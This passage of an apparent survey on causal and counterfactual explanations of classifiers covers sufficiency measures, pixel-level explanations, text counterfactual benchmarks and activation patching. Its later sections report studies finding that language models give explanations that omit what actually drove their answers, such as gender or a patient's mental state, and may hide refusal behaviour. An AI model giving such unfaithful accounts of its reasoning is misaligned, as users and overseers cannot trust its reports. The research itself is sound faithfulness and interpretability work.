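Beckers proves that several causal notions coincide when no feature affects another. These include the different readings of a counterfactual explanation and three forms of sufficiency: weak, strong and direct. Suppose again that savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 has savings of $40,000 and a total of $250,000. This income and deposit are weakly sufficient for the loan, because they guarantee it if nobody interferes with the savings. If the applicant then spends $20,000 of the savings, the total falls to $150,000 and the bank refuses. Savings of $45,001 are directly sufficient, because they guarantee the loan whatever anyone does to the other variables. Strong sufficiency lies in between, since the guarantee holds as long as people leave specified variables alone.

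In Beckers's account, a value can be part of a good sufficient explanation without being an actual cause. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire in an office, the sprinklers put it out, and the building survives. As long as the sprinklers work, the fire is sufficient for the building's survival, because it sets them off. But Beckers does not count the fire as a cause, because the absence of a fire would have guaranteed the same result without relying on sprinklers. When the features are independent, any value that belongs to a good sufficient explanation is an actual cause relative to some alternative. Halpern's definition then selects the same features, because by duality a feature appears in some sufficient explanation exactly when it appears in some minimal flipping set. The two definitions still group the features differently. For the approved applicant, Halpern's gives one cause with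 two parts, and Beckers's gives two causes.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Few features of a real classifier are strictly sufficient for its output, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use measures of degree that also come from Halpern's work. For a feature with the value a and an output y*, over a chosen range of cases, these are:

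α = P(the value a is a cause of y* | the feature is a and the output is y*)

β = P(the output is y* | someone sets the feature to a)

Here α measures necessity and β measures sufficiency. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues estimate both with counterfactual searches. To test necessity, they let the search change only one feature and record the share of requested counterfactuals it finds. To test sufficiency, they fix that feature, let all the others change, and record how far this share falls. For the approved applicant, income has a necessity of zero and a sufficiency of 100%. For the refused applicant, these figures are reversed.

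They used these tests to examine two popular methods that give each feature an importance score. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input and uses its coefficients as the scores. SHAP averages how much a feature adds to the output across combinations of the other features. The tests covered 200 cases from each of three datasets.

On German credit records, which have 20 features, the necessity of each of the three top-ranked features was at most 50% and often below 30%. Searches that could change only the other 17 features succeeded almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on these records and on census income data. The exception was a set of LendingClub loans, where LIME ranked the company's own loan grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP did so in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature alone was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but even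 in this dataset the top feature's sufficiency was below 20% in searches with DiCE.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changed. On the German data, DiCE's scores had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME or SHAP. In 98% of cases, DiCE's two most important features were ones LIME ranked 13th and 18th. The methods disagreed even more on a hospital admissions model with more than 200 features, where DiCE ranked triage measurements first, LIME ranked patients' main complaints first, and SHAP ranked demographic features first.

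Some disagreement is expected. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features are 1, LIME and SHAP give x₁ most of the credit because its weight is larger. But lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 flips the output, so a counterfactual search may change either feature. The design of the tests also lowers some scores. A feature with two possible values can supply only one changed record, so its necessity score must fall when the search requires several. And a search that can change 17 features at once will succeed more often than one that can change only a single feature.

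### The correction by Chockler and Halpern

Chockler and Halpern note that the definitions in the 2021 paper differ from Halpern's, although Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues present them as his. One difference is that in the 2021 version, the witness can take values that it did not actually have. In one example, a classifier outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and all three features are 1. By the 2021 definition, x₂ is an actual cause by itself, because it would be decisive if x₃ were 0. By Halpern's definition, x₂ and x₃ are a cause only together, because x₃ is actually 1. Chockler and Halpern regard the difference as an oversight with little effect, since the 2021 paper mostly uses the but-for test.

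The other main difference matters more for overdetermined outcomes. Chockler and Halpern imagine an election with three voters in which one vote is enough for the candidate to win. Ann's vote guarantees the victory, so it should count as an explanation. It does under Halpern's definition, which requires only that part of an explanation belong to some actual cause, even if that cause also includes other values. If Ann and Carl both vote for the candidate, their two votes are jointly a cause and Ann's is part of it. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues require that some part of the explanation be a complete actual cause in every case where the explanation and outcome both hold. Ann's vote fails this test because it is not a complete cause when someone else also votes for the candidate. Under their definition, the only explanation of the victory is all three votes together. For the approved applicant,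 the definition would also rule out income alone and savings alone as explanations.

Chockler and Halpern prove that the causal requirement in Halpern's definition is met automatically when inputs are independent. If every combination of inputs can occur and some change flips the output, any minimal sufficient set contains part of an actual cause. The correction doesn't change the percentages in the 2021 paper, but it changes what one can infer from them. A low necessity score means that changing the feature alone seldom flips the output, but the feature may still be part of a cause, as income is for the approved applicant.

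The set of cases used to compute these measures can distort them too. If a classifier labels nearly every brain scan "no tumour", a single ordinary pixel appears to explain that label very well, because almost every scan with that pixel value receives it. Chockler and Halpern suggest computing the probabilities only over patients with a suspected tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from every likely tumour site. If doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that would be enough.

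### Finding sufficient pixels in an image

Exact causes and responsibilities are hard to compute. Bertossi proves that for some classifiers, deciding whether a value's responsibility exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe, therefore looks for approximate answers. It treats each pixel as a switch that either shows the original value or masks it with a neutral one, and it needs only the classifier's label:

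1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles, with the rest of the image masked, and note which combinations keep the original label.
3. Give each rectangle a score of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest combination that needs this rectangle to keep the label.
4. Divide the rectangles in the smallest successful combination into four again, one at a time, leaving the others in that combination visible.
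5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four rectangles have the same score.
6. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions, share each rectangle's score among its pixels, and combine the results.
7. Begin with a fully masked image and restore the pixels in order of their scores until the original label returns.

If the label depends on the two rectangles in the left half of the image, each scores 1/2. This score is based on the size of a sufficient set, whereas the responsibility of the loan applicants' values is based on the size of a flipping set. The approved applicant's income would score 1 under this score's definition. The pixels that step 7 returns always produce the label on the masked background, but they may include a few more than necessary.

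The method assumes that pixels are causally independent. Chockler and colleagues argue that this is accurate for images, since covering a cat's ear does not change the pixels that show its eye. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because of how cameras work and how cats are built, but one does not cause the other. Chockler and Halpern, however, think that some images may contain causal connections between pixels, which current tools ignore. The first view seems right when the question is what the classifier does with a given set of pixel values, because whoever runs the test sets each value separately.

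The table gives the average explanation size, as a percentage of the image, for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which combine local patterns to analyze an image, and ViT is a transformer. Grad-CAM ranks regions using gradients from inside the network. Chockler and colleagues applied step 7 to every method's ranking.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
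|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| SHAP (kernel version) | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX's lead is unsurprising because, unlike the other methods, it was designed to find small sufficient sets. It is more interesting that ViT needed about five times as much of the image as the other two networks. In another test, Chockler and colleagues covered part of each photograph with a black patch that did not change the label. For ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch.

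Overdetermination is common in images. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening extended ReX to search for several sufficient sets with no pixels in common. With ResNet50, they found at least two such sets in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, and in 48% when each set had to reach at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. In one photograph of a tennis player, labelled "racket", two of the sets showed parts of the racket and a third showed part of the player's shorts, which the network labelled "racket" with slightly higher confidence. A tool that returned only one explanation could easily have missed the shorts.

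### When more of the original image changes the label

A set of pixels that produces a label on a masked background may not do so on other backgrounds. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 labels a whole photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A small set of its pixels was enough for that label when everything else was masked. When they restored 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both numbers), the label changed to "eft", a young newt.

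So the original set was not a sufficient explanation in the strict sense, which requires the label to stay the same whatever the other inputs are. Kelly and Chockler note that a minimal set that produces the label when all other pixels are masked is formally an actual cause in the fully masked image, because restoring it changes the output to "ladybug". In effect, ReX finds a counterfactual explanation of a blank picture. Kelly and Chockler also prove that a set that keeps the label under every partial masking must share a pixel with every set whose masking changes the label. This duality can fail for a set that keeps the label only when all other pixels are masked.

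They therefore look for "complete" sets, which produce the label when everything else is masked and whose masking alone changes the label. In a photograph of a washbasin, the classifier's confidence was only 0.04 on the pixels that were just sufficient for the label, compared with 0.6 on the whole image. Its confidence on the complete set was 0.757, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence took 82% of the image, including pixels that lowered the confidence.

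Kelly and Chockler measured such sets for ResNet50, MobileNet (a smaller convolutional network) and the transformer Swin-T on three collections of photographs. Across all of them, ReX needed an average of 2,173 pixels for sufficiency, about 4% of the image, while LIME's rankings needed about 14%. Grad-CAM's needed 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 and 30,465 on Swin-T. The methods differed much less when the set also had to match the original confidence. ReX then needed about 53% of the image, LIME 54% and Grad-CAM 59%. ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete sets, and MobileNet needed the most for sufficiency. All these figures come from masking with a single constant value, and the ladybug example shows how much the background can matter.

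### From causes to understanding

The philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causal explanation Beckers builds on, holds that an explanation should answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" by showing how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had differed "in various possible ways". A counterfactual explanation of a classifier partly meets this standard because it specifies a change to the input that would have altered the output, and anyone who can run the classifier can make that change.

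Even if this is true, such explanations may not give people a causal understanding of the model. Someone who knows only that savings of $30,001 would have been enough cannot work out what the bank would do with savings of $28,000 and an income of $85,001, because many classifiers that fit the first case would give different decisions in the second. Adding the other counterfactual, an income of $100,001, helps a great deal if the applicant knows that the bank uses a weighted sum, because the two counterfactuals then locate the decision boundary to within a dollar or so. If the bank might be using a random forest, the same two counterfactuals leave most of the classifier's behaviour undetermined. How far counterfactuals answer Woodward's question therefore depends on how many the recipient has and what they already know about the classifier.

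Another complaint is that knowing a change would flip the output doesn't show how the network arrived at that output. Woodward's standard, as Beckers quotes it, concerns how the outcome depends on the factors cited and doesn't require the intermediate steps. The position of a light switch explains why a lamp is on, even to someone who knows nothing about wiring. But knowing that a change would flip the output can still mislead someone about the dependence. If the approved applicant hears only that the bank would have refused someone with no savings and an income of $225,000, they may think approval required both high savings and a high income. A sufficient explanation would correct this.

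Beckers reserves causal explanation for claims that guide action in the world, and considers measures of association appropriate for explaining the model's own behaviour. The example from Janzing and colleagues is a good reason to disagree, because there an observational measure attributed influence to an input that the function ignores. Even an explanation purely about the model needs causal information.

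Whether people understand a classifier better once they know the causes of its output is an empirical question. Kelly and Chockler do not claim that their sets of pixels are easier to interpret than other explanations, and a scattered 4% of a photograph may mean little to most viewers. But an engineer who learns that a patch of a tennis player's shorts is enough for the classifier to output the label "racket" has a good reason to check the training data.

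## Changing concepts in text, and language models that explain themselves

A classifier that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews may give a low rating because of the service, but no single word carries that information. The reviewer may call the waiter rude, describe a long wait and add that nobody apologised. Deleting "rude" might change nothing, because the rest of the complaint is enough for a low rating. Single pixels are even less suitable as units to change. People who ask about a rating usually want to know about concepts such as service or food, which they can name but which are spread over many input values. To test whether service matters, an experimenter has to rewrite everything in the review that expresses it and leave the rest alone, which is much harder than changing an entry on a loan form.

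### From deleting words to rewriting sentences

Early work changed individual words. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) defines an explanation of a document's label as a minimal set of words whose deletion changes that label. One of the paper's classifiers helps advertisers avoid web pages with adult content. Removing "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" together changed the label of one page. Adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which may explain why "welcome" is in the set.

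Their search first deletes each word on its own. It then adds words to whichever set of deleted words has lowered the classifier's score most, skipping any set that contains an explanation it has already found. The first explanation it finds is guaranteed to be as small as possible for a linear classifier that uses only whether each word is present, but not for other classifiers.

Deleting words can show why a page received the label "adult", but not what another page would have needed to receive it, because deletion only removes evidence. Martens and Provost set that second problem aside. Deletion can also leave ungrammatical text, which a classifier trained on ordinary prose may handle unpredictably. For example, removing "rude" from "excellent lobster, but rude waiter" leaves "excellent lobster, but waiter".

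Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used a language model to write replacements. Their editor is T5, a model that can fill gaps in text:

1. Train the editor to fill gaps in documents, giving it each document's label along with the incomplete text.
2. Use the classifier's gradients to find the words in the original document that matter most.
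3. Blank out some of these words, give the editor the desired label, and collect 15 versions of the text. Search for the smallest share of blanks that works, up to 55% of the words.
4. Run the classifier on every version, and stop when one receives the desired label. Otherwise, keep the three best versions and repeat, for at most three rounds.

In one exam question, the writer of a letter promises to meet Ann at the train station, and the model answers that she will travel by train. To get the answer "on foot", MiCE changed the meeting place to "your home on foot". It also changed "our town is small" to "our house is small", which is not obviously relevant to the answer.

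MiCE flipped the label of almost every film review in the test by changing 17% of the words on average. It flipped 99% of topic labels by changing 26% of the words, and 92% of answers to exam questions by changing 33%. Without the training in step 1, the editor changed 36% of the words in film reviews, so most of the reduction came from training it on which words go with which label. The search took about 15 seconds per review.

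The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes Polyjuice, a 2021 tool in which the language model GPT-2 learns from existing collections of counterfactual sentences and then rewrites a given sentence without using the classifier. The user then runs the classifier on the results and keeps those that change its output most. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) adds that users can request a type of change, such as negation, and mark where it should go. The survey questions whether the results explain a particular classifier, since the classifier only filters them. Any sentence that flips the output is still a true counterfactual, but nothing in the rewriting stage favours the smallest change.

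Researchers now often ask a general-purpose language model to make the edit, with an instruction such as "change the candidates' ages and keep everything else the same". This requires no special training, but researchers need to check the result because the model may change more than instructed.

### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C, which is either present (1) or absent (0), on a classifier f as:

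CaCE(C, f) = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)].

X is the image or text, and E is the average over inputs. In the causal model behind this formula, the concepts cause the input and the input causes the output. Setting a concept is harder than setting a pixel to a number, because it requires some account of what the input would have been with the concept changed. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other.

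Comparing existing inputs instead of changing them is misleading when concepts are correlated. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish vertical bars (1) from horizontal bars (0) on a biased dataset, in which 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. Recolouring a bar nevertheless left the trained network's output unchanged, so colour had no causal effect on it. With equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars, an accurate network's average output would be 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones. Comparing only these averages would wrongly suggest that colour had an effect of 0.8. TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations, gave colour the highest possible importance score of 1.0.

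Goyal and colleagues could change only the colour of the bars because they had generated the images themselves. For natural images they used a generative model, which can reintroduce the problem. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in the model's training data, it may also add a car when asked to add a bicycle.

The formula also averages over inputs, so a concept that raises some outputs and lowers others by the same amount has an effect of zero. To explain a single decision, researchers therefore use the individual effect, f(x′) − f(x), where x′ is the original input x with only the concept changed.

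### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write the counterfactual texts, starting from 2,299 real restaurant reviews. The workers had to change what a review said about food, service, ambiance or noise, for example by making the food sound bad or removing any opinion of it, while keeping everything else constant. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating drops from four stars to two.

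The full collection contains 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text and five rated it overall. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The overall ratings can be used to measure how much each aspect matters to readers. The table compares these effects, in stars, with those for a classifier, BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the ratings.

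| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and both sets have the same order. But BERT reacted about 45% more strongly to service than people did. This may be because restaurants with bad service often have other faults too, so a classifier trained on ordinary reviews can treat bad service as a sign of them.

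The collection is mainly for testing explanation methods. Without seeing the rewritten review, each method estimates how much the classifier's output would change if a given aspect changed. Abraham and colleagues then run the classifier on the rewritten review and measure how far the estimate was from the actual change in direction, size, and both together.

They compared six published methods with a simple baseline called matching. To estimate the effect of bad food on a review with good decor and rude service, matching finds another real review with bad food, good decor and rude service, and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two. Matching did best overall. Only two methods equalled it on any measure: INLP, which removes a concept from the network's activations, and S-Learner, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs using the aspect labels.

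The comparison was somewhat uneven because Matching and S-Learner received the direction of the change and predicted labels for all the aspects, while TCAV and several others received neither. Even so, finding a similar review works better than examining the network's activations, which is a poor result for the more elaborate methods.

### Texts from a known causal model

Human editors can only guess what the original reviewer would have written after a different meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this guesswork by generating the texts from their own structural causal model. Their three datasets contain interviews with nurses about the risk of workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each dataset has at least eight concepts related by equations, and GPT-4o turns their values into a text of 300 to 350 words.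 The model also receives a template and details about the imaginary author, which make the texts more varied.

Toker and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps to create a counterfactual, keeping background conditions fixed, including the template and the author's details. GPT-4o then generates the text again without random sampling. In the job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing the applicant's gender may also change their qualifications. CEBaB's editors instead held the other aspects fixed, so the two benchmarks measure different effects.

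The table gives averages over five classifiers and the three datasets. The error is the distance between estimated and actual effects. The last column shows how often a method correctly predicted which of two changes would have the larger effect on a given output. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
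| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.45 | 69% |
| Matching by general text similarity | 0.49 | 65% |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |

The best method trains a separate model to predict the same label as the classifier and treats two texts as similar if that model represents them similarly. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a classifier trained on the same task, and 0.48 for GPT-4o, which had no such training.

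Edits by language models did poorly here, although they had outperformed matching on CEBaB in an earlier study. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps when human edits are the standard. Another likely reason is that an editor has to guess how the other concepts would respond, and the right answer depends on equations that the researchers invented. The result is a reason not to treat a fluent edit as the true counterfactual, but it does not show that such edits are bad at changing one concept while the others stay fixed.

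Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o reacts little to demographic concepts, and attribute this to training against bias. In the interviews with nurses, changing gender moved its predictions by 0.59, compared with 1.27 in the causal model, and changing age moved them by 0.30, compared with 1.15. But changing race moved them by 0.72, more than the 0.48 in the causal model. GPT-4o had not learned from these data, so there was no reason to expect its reactions to match the causal model, and attributing them to training against bias remains a guess.

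### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A language model can also act as the classifier, and a user can simply ask it what would have changed its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced a way of checking the reply. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, illustrate it with a film review:

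1. The model labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative.
2. Asked for a minimal edit that would make the label positive, it writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising."
3. In a new conversation, the model labels the edited review, and the counterfactual passes if the label is positive.

The new conversation prevents the model's earlier answer from influencing the later one. If the label flips, the statement is true of the model, regardless of how the model arrived at it. But replacing a whole review with praise would also pass this test, so passing does not show that the edit is minimal or that it isolates what mattered.

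Nobody can check every possible text for a smaller edit. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using simple records described in words. The models predicted a person's income from age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible records, so the researchers could run each model on all of them to find its exact decision boundary and the smallest change that would flip each answer.

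They measured distance by taking the change in each feature as a fraction of its range, then averaging over all the features. The housing data has four features, and bedrooms range from one to five, so adding one bedroom and changing nothing else gives a distance of a quarter divided by four, or 0.0625. Excess distance is how much further a proposed change goes than the smallest change that alters the model's prediction.

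The researchers tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. They asked only for a counterfactual in one prompt, and in the other they asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it.

| Result | Plain request | Request for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped, income task, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
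| Exactly the smallest change, all tasks and models | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance, o3, income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Excess distance, o3, house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Excess distance, o3, heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The excess distances include only changes that flipped the answer. With the plain request, o3's changes always flipped it but were often extreme. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That counterfactual is true but reveals almost nothing about where the boundary lies. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to flip the answer. These false counterfactuals are more harmful, because a patient might act on a target that would not have changed the prediction.

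Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable answers were not the main problem, since 91.4% of Llama's failed counterfactuals on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four records 98% to 100% of the time. They then read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces from the housing task and found that the model never tried to predict its own answer to the changed record. Instructing it to do so raised the share of flipped answers only from 21.4% to 23.3%. All seven models are now well behind the best available, but within this group, more capable models were not clearly better at the task.

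Kalyvas and colleagues found that size had a strong effect in two families of older open models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used film reviews and a task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. The table shows how often each model's edits changed its own answer with the standard prompt.

| Model | Film reviews | Statements and passages |
|---|---|---|
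| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

This prompt also asked for minimal changes, yet the larger models succeeded far more often than the models in the earlier study did with numerical records. The difference is probably due in large part to the tasks. Replacing "dull" with "enjoyable" goes well past the decision boundary in one step, whereas a blood pressure reading can change by a few points without crossing it. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text the edits kept, but could not compare the edits with the smallest possible ones.

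Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how many of the edits fell within passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. For film reviews, the share rose from about 30% in the smallest Qwen model to 59% in the largest. Asking the models to list the decisive words first, and then change only those words, usually increased the overlap further. They conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better while flipping fewer answers. In their results, however, it flipped more answers than the standard prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons, and it lowered the flip rate on both tasks only for the three largest Qwen models.

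### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Language models usually explain their answers with reasons instead of counterfactuals, but changing the input can test those reasons too. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never mentioned gender.

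Their general method has GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write versions in which one concept is missing or has a different value. The effect of a concept C is the average difference between the model's answers to the changed and original questions:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ).

P is the probability of each answer Y, c′ is a new value of the concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. A second score is the share of the model's explanations that cite the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across concepts, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that change the model's answers.

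In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | Effect, GPT-3.5 | Cited, GPT-3.5 | Effect, GPT-4o | Cited, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
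| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models nearly always answered that the question could not be settled, and explained that the men's behaviour was ambiguous. But when the editor removed the references to wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, although his behaviour was just as ambiguous as before. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the models refuse to judge when a question mentions social identity, and that the explanations hide this.

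On 30 questions of this kind, the faithfulness score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave the most faithful explanations. The individual cases are more convincing. In a question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

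However, a small measured effect does not prove that a cited reason is false, because two passages in a question may carry the same information, and either one alone may be enough to produce the answer. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once. Some of GPT-4o's edits also contained errors.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

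A more favourable picture comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. The observer, another language model, sees a model's answer about one case, such as a patient who may have heart disease. It then predicts the model's answer about a similar case that differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. Both cases come from real data, so the changed case is realistic. The researchers measure the benefit as:

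gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In the Qwen family, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that self-explanations help, in a test that covered a single domain and used counterfactuals written by language models.

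Some explanations made prediction worse. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men.

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness often treat a single run as conclusive. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by running two models repeatedly. An observer that always predicted the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas the explanations achieved about 35%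 for each, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the shortfall. *From Plausible to Actionable* also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions less accurate. When that happens, the explanation describes behaviour that differs from how the model behaves when it isn't asked to explain itself.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether a model has special information about itself by replacing its explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were slightly better in every family. The gain for the GPT-5 family was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, and for Gemma 3 it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Most of the benefit came from information that a model from another family could also supply, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease.

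This helps reconcile the result with the failures on numerical records. An observer who learns that a prediction depended mainly on age can often guess the prediction for a patient 20 years older, without knowing the exact age at which it changes. A counterfactual explanation has to give that age correctly, and the surest way to find it is still to change the record and run the model again.

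## How interventions on a network's internal components work

Changing a classifier's inputs cannot reveal which internal values carry the inputs' influence to the output, as the example of the two loan programs showed. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the same point about language models in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. A model might pass a test by the intended reasoning or by memorising patterns that correlate with the right answers.

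To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to change an activation and see what happens to the output. Reading the activations is not enough, because a probe, a small classifier trained on them, may recover a fact that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out from the ripples which word they spelled. The ripples contain the information, but nothing in the pond depends on it.

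### Activation patching, step by step

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains activation patching with an example from grammar. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. After "The manager", a good model prefers "is" to "are", and after "The managers" it prefers "are". Take "The manager" as the base input and "The managers" as the source input. The following procedure tests whether a particular activation helps to carry the difference between singular and plural:

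1. Run the source input and store the value of the activation.
2. Run the base input and record the probabilities of "is" and "are".
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activation with the stored value and let the rest of the computation continue as usual.
4. Compare the probabilities from steps 2 and 3.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same input words, so any difference must come from the replaced activation. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) writes the replacement as do(a = a′), where a′ is the activation's value on the other input. This is Pearl's intervention applied to an equation inside the network. The activation can be the output of one neuron, the output of an attention head (a component that moves information between words), or a vector of values.

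Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measure the model's preference as a ratio, y = P(are)/P(is). With x for the base input, x′ for the source input and z for the activation, they define:

total effect = y(x′) / y(x) − 1

indirect effect = y(x with z := z(x′)) / y(x) − 1

The total effect measures how the output changes when the input changes, and the indirect effect measures how much of that change passes through z. Suppose the model gives "is" 20% and "are" 1% after "The manager", and the reverse after "The managers". The ratio of "are" to "is" rises from 0.05 to 20, so the total effect, measured as the relative increase in the ratio, is 399. If the patched run gives "is" 15% and "are" 3%, the ratio is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 3. The activation has made "are" four times as likely relative to "is",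 although "is" remains more likely.

How important the activation looks depends on the measure. The indirect effect is less than 1% of the total effect if we use the ratio of the two probabilities, and 18% if we use their difference. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, uses the logarithm of the ratio, which would give 23%.

### The source input is part of the result

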